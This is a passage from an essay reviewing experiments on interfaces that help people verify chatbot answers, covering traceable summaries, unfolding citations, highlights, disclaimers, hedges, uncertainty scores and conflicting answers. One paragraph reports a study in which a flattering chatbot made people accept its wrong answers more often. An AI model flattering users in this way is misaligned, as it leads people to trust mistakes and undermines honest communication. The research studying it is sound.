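Most sources aren't tables. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) does something similar for prose by linking phrases in an AI summary to passages in the document it summarises. GPT-4 wrote the summary, divided it into small claims and matched each claim to a passage. The summary and the document appear side by side, and when the reader holds the cursor over "apart from an abnormal heart sound", the doctor's original note about a murmur lights up.

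Twenty people, about half aged 60 or over, answered questions about patients' medical notes. Four questions were about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. In one summary, for example, the doctor ordered tests for blood pressure, though the note recorded that it was stable. Each person answered two of these questions with the links and two with only the plain texts side by side.

With the links, 28 of 40 answers were correct (70 per cent), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5 per cent) without them. Average time fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. People without the links got most answers wrong but were about as confident as people who had them. On summaries that physicians had verified, 90 per cent of answers were correct with the links and 75 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

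This is the best result for any of these designs, but the conditions favoured it. People had to search only one short note, usually about 300 words, and the question had already directed them to the part of the summary that was wrong. A chatbot user has no such question and may have ten long pages to search.

A model also generates the links. Physicians checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Many of the wrong ones came from errors in the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a false link could make a reader think the source supports a claim when it doesn't.

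### Citations that unfold

None of these designs goes past the first source. If the cited page repeats somebody else's finding, the reader still has to track that down. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a tool for scientific questions that unfolds a citation in stages:

1. The reader clicks a sentence in the answer, and the tool divides it into separate claims.
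2. She picks a claim and sees how many passages in the cited papers support or contradict it, and how many of them report the paper's own findings or pass on another paper's.
3. She reads the passages.
4. She opens one in the original paper, which scrolls to the highlighted words, with a short generated explanation beside it.
5. If the passage relies on another paper, she can expand it to see passages from that paper.

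The fifth step is close to tracing testimony. In the dolphin case, it would take a reader from someone's remark about the 2001 study to what Reiss and Marino wrote.

Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes on one claim using the tool with unfolding citations, and ten minutes on another using a commercial program for chatting with papers. Both tools had the same sources loaded. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence, and a grader who didn't know which tool they had used marked the results. The average mark was 4.0 with the unfolding citations and 2.9 with the chat program. For factual correctness alone, the averages were 4.1 and 3.1. The experiment didn't measure speed, since the time was fixed, and it didn't test whether students would catch planted errors.

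Using the tool, the students opened a median of 20 passages in the original papers, and 12 of the 15 expanded at least one to see the work behind it. They also remembered more of the evidence, 51 per cent compared with 17 per cent, but the test used passages chosen from the new tool, which gave that tool an advantage.

The researchers had asked these trained readers to study a single claim, so we can't infer from their diligence what an ordinary user would do. The prototype is too slow for a real product, and the researchers could retrieve only about three quarters of the underlying papers, even after finding some by hand. The prototype also draws only on papers the answer cites. If the answer leaves out every critic, the count of contradicting passages will be zero, which a reader could mistake for agreement.

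### When a faster check is a worse one

Readers may judge an answer faster because the evidence is easier to find, or because something on the screen has convinced them they don't need to look for it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second. Their method makes a model repeat the question with the important facts marked, then mark where its answer uses those facts. Software shows the matching pairs in colour. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes per answer to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Some saw the colours and others saw the same answers without them.

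| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

The students' scores varied so much that the gain on right answers could easily be chance. The loss on wrong answers is harder to dismiss as chance. A model can pick out 17 and 24 as the relevant facts, colour them in its working and still multiply them wrongly. The colours show that the answer used facts from the question, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that it was correct.

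Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the highlights should help on balance. Taken at face value, the figures support this as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with highlights would accept about 51 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than people without them, which would probably be a bad trade for medical advice.

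*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compares the claims in an AI answer about research papers with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they relied on the model's text about as much as before and were no less confident. One possible explanation in the paper is that learning the interface left them too little time to rewrite anything. If so, more practice might help, but people who doubt an answer and still rely on it just as much aren't protected from its mistakes.

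*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested whether people learn to judge claims better if they practice by seeing the evidence before the AI's answer, so that they can form their own view. It assigned 552 Americans to train on ten health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims from evidence alone. The evidence-first group did no better, and the estimate slightly favored the answer-first group. The AI's answers in the training were always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing the evidence first helps people catch a wrong one.

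These experiments also don't show whether people check more often when checking is easier, because participants in nearly all of them were told to judge a claim. The 20 per cent saving from linked figures therefore applies to people who have already decided to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and others in which adding sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though some still accepted wrong answers. A design could do harm if it makes everyone more confident but only a few people verify the sources. A company could test for this, as none of these studies did, by adding quoted passages for a random half of its users and counting how many wrong answers each half accepted.

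### The dolphin answer with a link and with a quotation

Suppose a chatbot answers "bottlenose dolphins" and cites the Deseret News report with a bare link. The reader might take a minute to open the page, look for the sentence saying dolphins were the first nonprimates to pass, and compare it with the answer. While looking, she will probably see Gallup's doubt about the results and the names of the researchers and the journal.

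Suppose the chatbot shows that one sentence from the report beside its answer. She is much more likely to compare the two, because it takes five seconds and she doesn't have to leave the page. But Gallup's doubt is in another paragraph, and the name of the journal may be too. She has confirmed that the newspaper supports the answer, but she has learned less about whether to believe it than she would have from reading the whole report.

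A quotation can make a wrong answer harder to catch. If the chatbot answers "Asian elephants" with a bare link to the 2006 paper, a reader who opens it can spot the mistake because the abstract mentions dolphins. If the chatbot must also supply a supporting quotation, it is more likely to quote a sentence about an elephant touching the mark on her head than the one about dolphins. That quotation would be genuine and would pass an exact-match test. A careful reader might notice that it doesn't contain the word "first", but she would no longer see the sentence that shows the answer is false.

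Showing the whole abstract instead of one sentence would fix this. Searching the cited page for passages relevant to the question, rather than to the answer, would also fix it. A search for the first non-primate to pass a mirror test should also find the mention of dolphins, which the unfolding citations could list as evidence against the claim. Neither method helps if the model quotes a web page that calls elephants the first and never mentions dolphins, because a quotation that matches the answer gives the reader no reason to look for another source.

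## Designs that prompt people to doubt and check

A quotation beside an answer makes checking quicker, but only for someone who wants to check. Other designs try to encourage checking, for instance with a warning, an admission of uncertainty or a second answer that contradicts the first.

Studies of these designs often merge three outcomes. People may check more, accept fewer wrong answers (less overreliance), and lose trust in right answers, which is a drawback. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and people accept 80 per cent of both its right and wrong answers. If a warning lowers both rates to 60 per cent, people accept 2 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers would still consider the warning a success.

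### Disclaimers

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on what makes people choose to verify an AI search answer. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features and estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The 1,417 German participants saw answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers differed in whether they had a disclaimer about verifying, which sources they cited, whether the content was true, and what it was about. Each feature had three or four versions, which made 108 possible combinations.

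Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The content's truth and topic both affected that choice. People were more likely to verify an answer they already doubted, but a topic's personal relevance had no consistent effect. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted them.

Knor and colleagues warn that cues meant to encourage verification may discourage it. Their results support this for credible sources but not for disclaimers, which produced no detectable increase in what people said they would verify. Intentions are usually easier to change than behaviour, so if a disclaimer doesn't change intentions, I wouldn't expect it to lead many people to check the sources.

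In an experiment by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 508 people got information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from a chatbot. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data also had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their earlier attitudes mattered more.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, had better results with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. All of them saw screenshots of chatbot answers about travel and sleep. Half also saw source labels and a short note warning that the answer might be incomplete and recommending that they check authoritative sources. These additions raised the intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. In the group that saw them, 42 per cent opened a panel of source information, compared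 with 27 per cent of the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

Trust fell slightly, from 5.39 to 5.20. The answers gave cautious advice and had no planted errors, so much of the lost trust was probably in sound answers, and the experiment couldn't show whether people would have caught a mistake. The source labels were placeholders such as "authoritative source A". People who have just read a recommendation to check may say they will because that seems to be the expected answer.

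### "I'm not sure, but…"

A hedge at the start of an answer is harder to overlook than a notice below it. In an early test, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The table gives estimates from their statistical models.

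| | AI answers, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they used their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
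| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. They did better on the questions the AI got wrong and no worse on those it got right. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

The evidence on checking is weaker. The three groups with AI answers didn't differ detectably in how often they opened links or searched. But people in the first-person group reported searching for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. The hedges also made people in this group less willing to use the system, which gives a company a reason to leave hedges out.

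Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group shows that hedging can also do harm. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered the share of correct answers from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised that share from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent. At those rates, an impersonal hedge does more good than harm only on answers with more than about a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is between a quarter and a third. These rough estimates suggest that a chatbot should hedge only its most doubtful answers.

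Later tests have had mixed results. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people opened the source for 70 per cent of answers with "I'm not sure" and 30 per cent of those without it. That would be a large effect, but the pilot had only six participants. Their acceptance of answers whose citations matched also fell from 63 to 57 per cent, and the results don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

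In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used uncertainty scores instead of hedges. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no scores. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

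None of the scores made people detectably more accurate. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and agreement rose whether the AI was right or wrong. Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them opened a link for 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent without scores, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34. One of them saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". Their checks were somewhat better targeted, since they searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

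Models often underestimate their own uncertainty, which may explain part of this. A wrong answer with a low uncertainty score looks as if somebody has already checked it. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, coloured figures prompted useful follow-up questions, but the colours marked the figures likely to be wrong. The highlighting in *Human Trust in AI Search* lowered trust without making people spend longer on the answers.

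### Conflicting answers

Someone who gets the answer "bottlenose dolphins" from a chatbot usually doesn't learn that it might have answered "Asian elephants". A company could run the question several times and show her both answers.

In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people read one, two or three generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable but did better on questions about the text. The benefit was greatest with two passages. The conflict seems to have made people read more closely, though the experiment didn't measure whether they would look for evidence elsewhere.

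Other experiments are less encouraging. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing several responses had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Some participants compared the responses to check them, but one took the disagreement as a sign that the system knew more. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a judgement, saw predictions from several AI systems and could then change their minds. When the systems disagreed, people were more likely to keep a correct first judgement. But with three systems they were no more accurate overall than when the systems agreed, and with five they were less accurate on two of the three tasks. So disagreement can reduce overreliance but also lead people to miss out on good advice.

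Showing several answers can also mislead people when the answers agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an interface that separately showed an AI system's conclusions from each kind of data. People followed the advice more when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. One suggested reason is that the interface didn't explain what disagreement meant. A chatbot that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it in most of its runs, and a reader who saw the answer "elephants" five times would be more confident in it than if she had seen it once.

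Conflict seems to help more when readers can settle it themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The AI's explanation answered yes, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the effect on trust in right answers is unknown.

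A reader can settle the conflict between the answers "dolphins" and "elephants" by checking the dates of the two journal articles, but not by arithmetic. Showing both answers with a link to each article would give the reader a reason to check and a way to do it. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Forcing people to stop and think

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a professional reconsider a first impression. An AI tool might make people give their own answer first, wait before seeing the AI's answer, or write down why that answer could be wrong. According to the paper's review of earlier work, asking people to consider why a suggestion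 might be wrong reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. But people found the most effective interventions the most frustrating.

Forcing functions don't always reduce overreliance. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found they can worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Perhaps people who have completed a required step feel that they have already checked.

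Thinking harder about an answer isn't the same as checking it. A shopper asked to estimate the calories in a meal before seeing the AI's figure can draw on what they already know, but someone who has never heard of the dolphin experiment can only guess why "elephants" might be wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for a first answer in their 2024 experiment because they expected people to be unable to answer the medical questions on their own. People also ask chatbots many questions they couldn't answer themselves.

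Studies of forcing functions often don't measure whether people check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance, and lists one on forcing functions and nutrition advice under scepticism and reliance but not verification. Yazan and colleagues recorded page visits, but they made everyone wait ten seconds, so we can't tell whether the delay helped.

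A less warm tone is easier for users to tolerate. Yazan and colleagues' flattering chatbot made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but no less likely to check them. *Chat but Verify* found that a conversational style raised trust in a chatbot that was giving misinformation, while using a verification feature made the misinformation less credible. A neutral tone therefore looks like an easy way to reduce overreliance, but there is little sign that it leads people to open sources. Its effect on trust in correct answers is less clear.

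### Holding back the answer

A search company can also remove the ready-made answer or move it down the page. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) argue for a less drastic approach, in which AI tools support people's own reasoning instead of replacing it.

In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the group without AI answers reported searching the internet for 93 per cent of questions, although most of those searches must have been to find an answer rather than check one. This group got more questions right than the group given unhedged AI answers, and took about half a minute less per question.

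But the AI was wrong half the time. People who didn't see its answer did 10.6 percentage points worse when it was right and 31.7 points better when it was wrong. At those rates, removing the answer makes people more accurate only if the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If it were wrong on 5 per cent of questions, people would get about 86 per cent right with its answer and 77 per cent without it. Today's chatbots are more accurate than Copilot was in 2023, so removing their answers would probably do more harm than good on most everyday questions.

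The time saved in that experiment is also unusual. People with the AI had a paragraph to read, and they opened its links for about a third of the questions. In the experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues and by Kaiser and colleagues, people with the AI tool finished faster than people with a search engine. Satisfaction may fall less than speed, since people whose AI Overviews were hidden rated Google no lower.

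A company could keep the answer but drop the explanation. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave people answers with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Likely to ask a follow-up after a right answer | 71% | 28% | 34% | 13% |

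When answers came without an explanation or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Dropping the explanation made people much keener to ask a follow-up question, but they also accepted fewer right answers. Adding links to a bare answer led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

This seems to conflict with the German experiment, where cited sources didn't encourage verification, but links can help without making everyone check. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one. Those who opened a link under a wrong answer were correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The links were also better than many real ones. The researchers took them from a separate AI search engine and found that they tended to be accurate, so the links often contradicted the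 wrong answers.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) tested another design that keeps the answer, by placing web search results next to it. People rated false content as less accurate when they saw the results, whether static or dynamic. With dynamic results, they also rated true content as more accurate. Dynamic results therefore had the best effect on trust of any design here, but the results have to be good. Aslett and colleagues found that searching can strengthen belief in false news.

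On this evidence, first-person hedges come closest to increasing checking without reducing trust in right answers. People searched more when answers were hedged and, as a group, did no worse when the AI was right. Independent links and search results helped people tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well, but largely by showing them evidence. The larger experiments give little reason to expect either benefit from disclaimers.

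### When people get used to a prompt

People may start to ignore a warning after seeing it many times. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many computer warnings that they stop responding to them. The experiments on hedges, uncertainty scores and links can't show whether this would happen with chatbots, because they typically lasted only 15 to 25 minutes per person. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with repeated use.

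The longer studies described earlier did not test prompts that people see repeatedly. Training people to look at the evidence before the AI's answer brought no detectable benefit eight days later. Hiding AI Overviews raised clicks in an experiment that lasted up to two weeks, but hiding them doesn't depend on anyone noticing a message, so people have less to get used to.

Ignoring a warning can also be sensible. If a chatbot gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong and puts the same warning on all 100, a reader who checks every answer will make 95 unnecessary checks to find 5 mistakes. If the chatbot instead hedges 3 of the 5 wrong answers and about 5 of the 95 right ones, she will find a mistake in roughly three of every eight hedged answers she checks, which gives her a reason to keep responding to the hedge. That rate is also above the rough threshold at which first-person hedges did more good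 than harm. She would still miss the 2 wrong answers without a hedge, and their confident wording might make her less likely to check them.

A company could test this by randomly splitting users into three groups for several months. One group would see selective hedges, another a warning on every answer, and the third neither. The company would have to compare how often each group opened sources in the first week and the last, and how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Without the data on accepted answers, a fall in checking could mean either that people had stopped noticing the hedges or that they had learned which answers they could safely leave unchecked.
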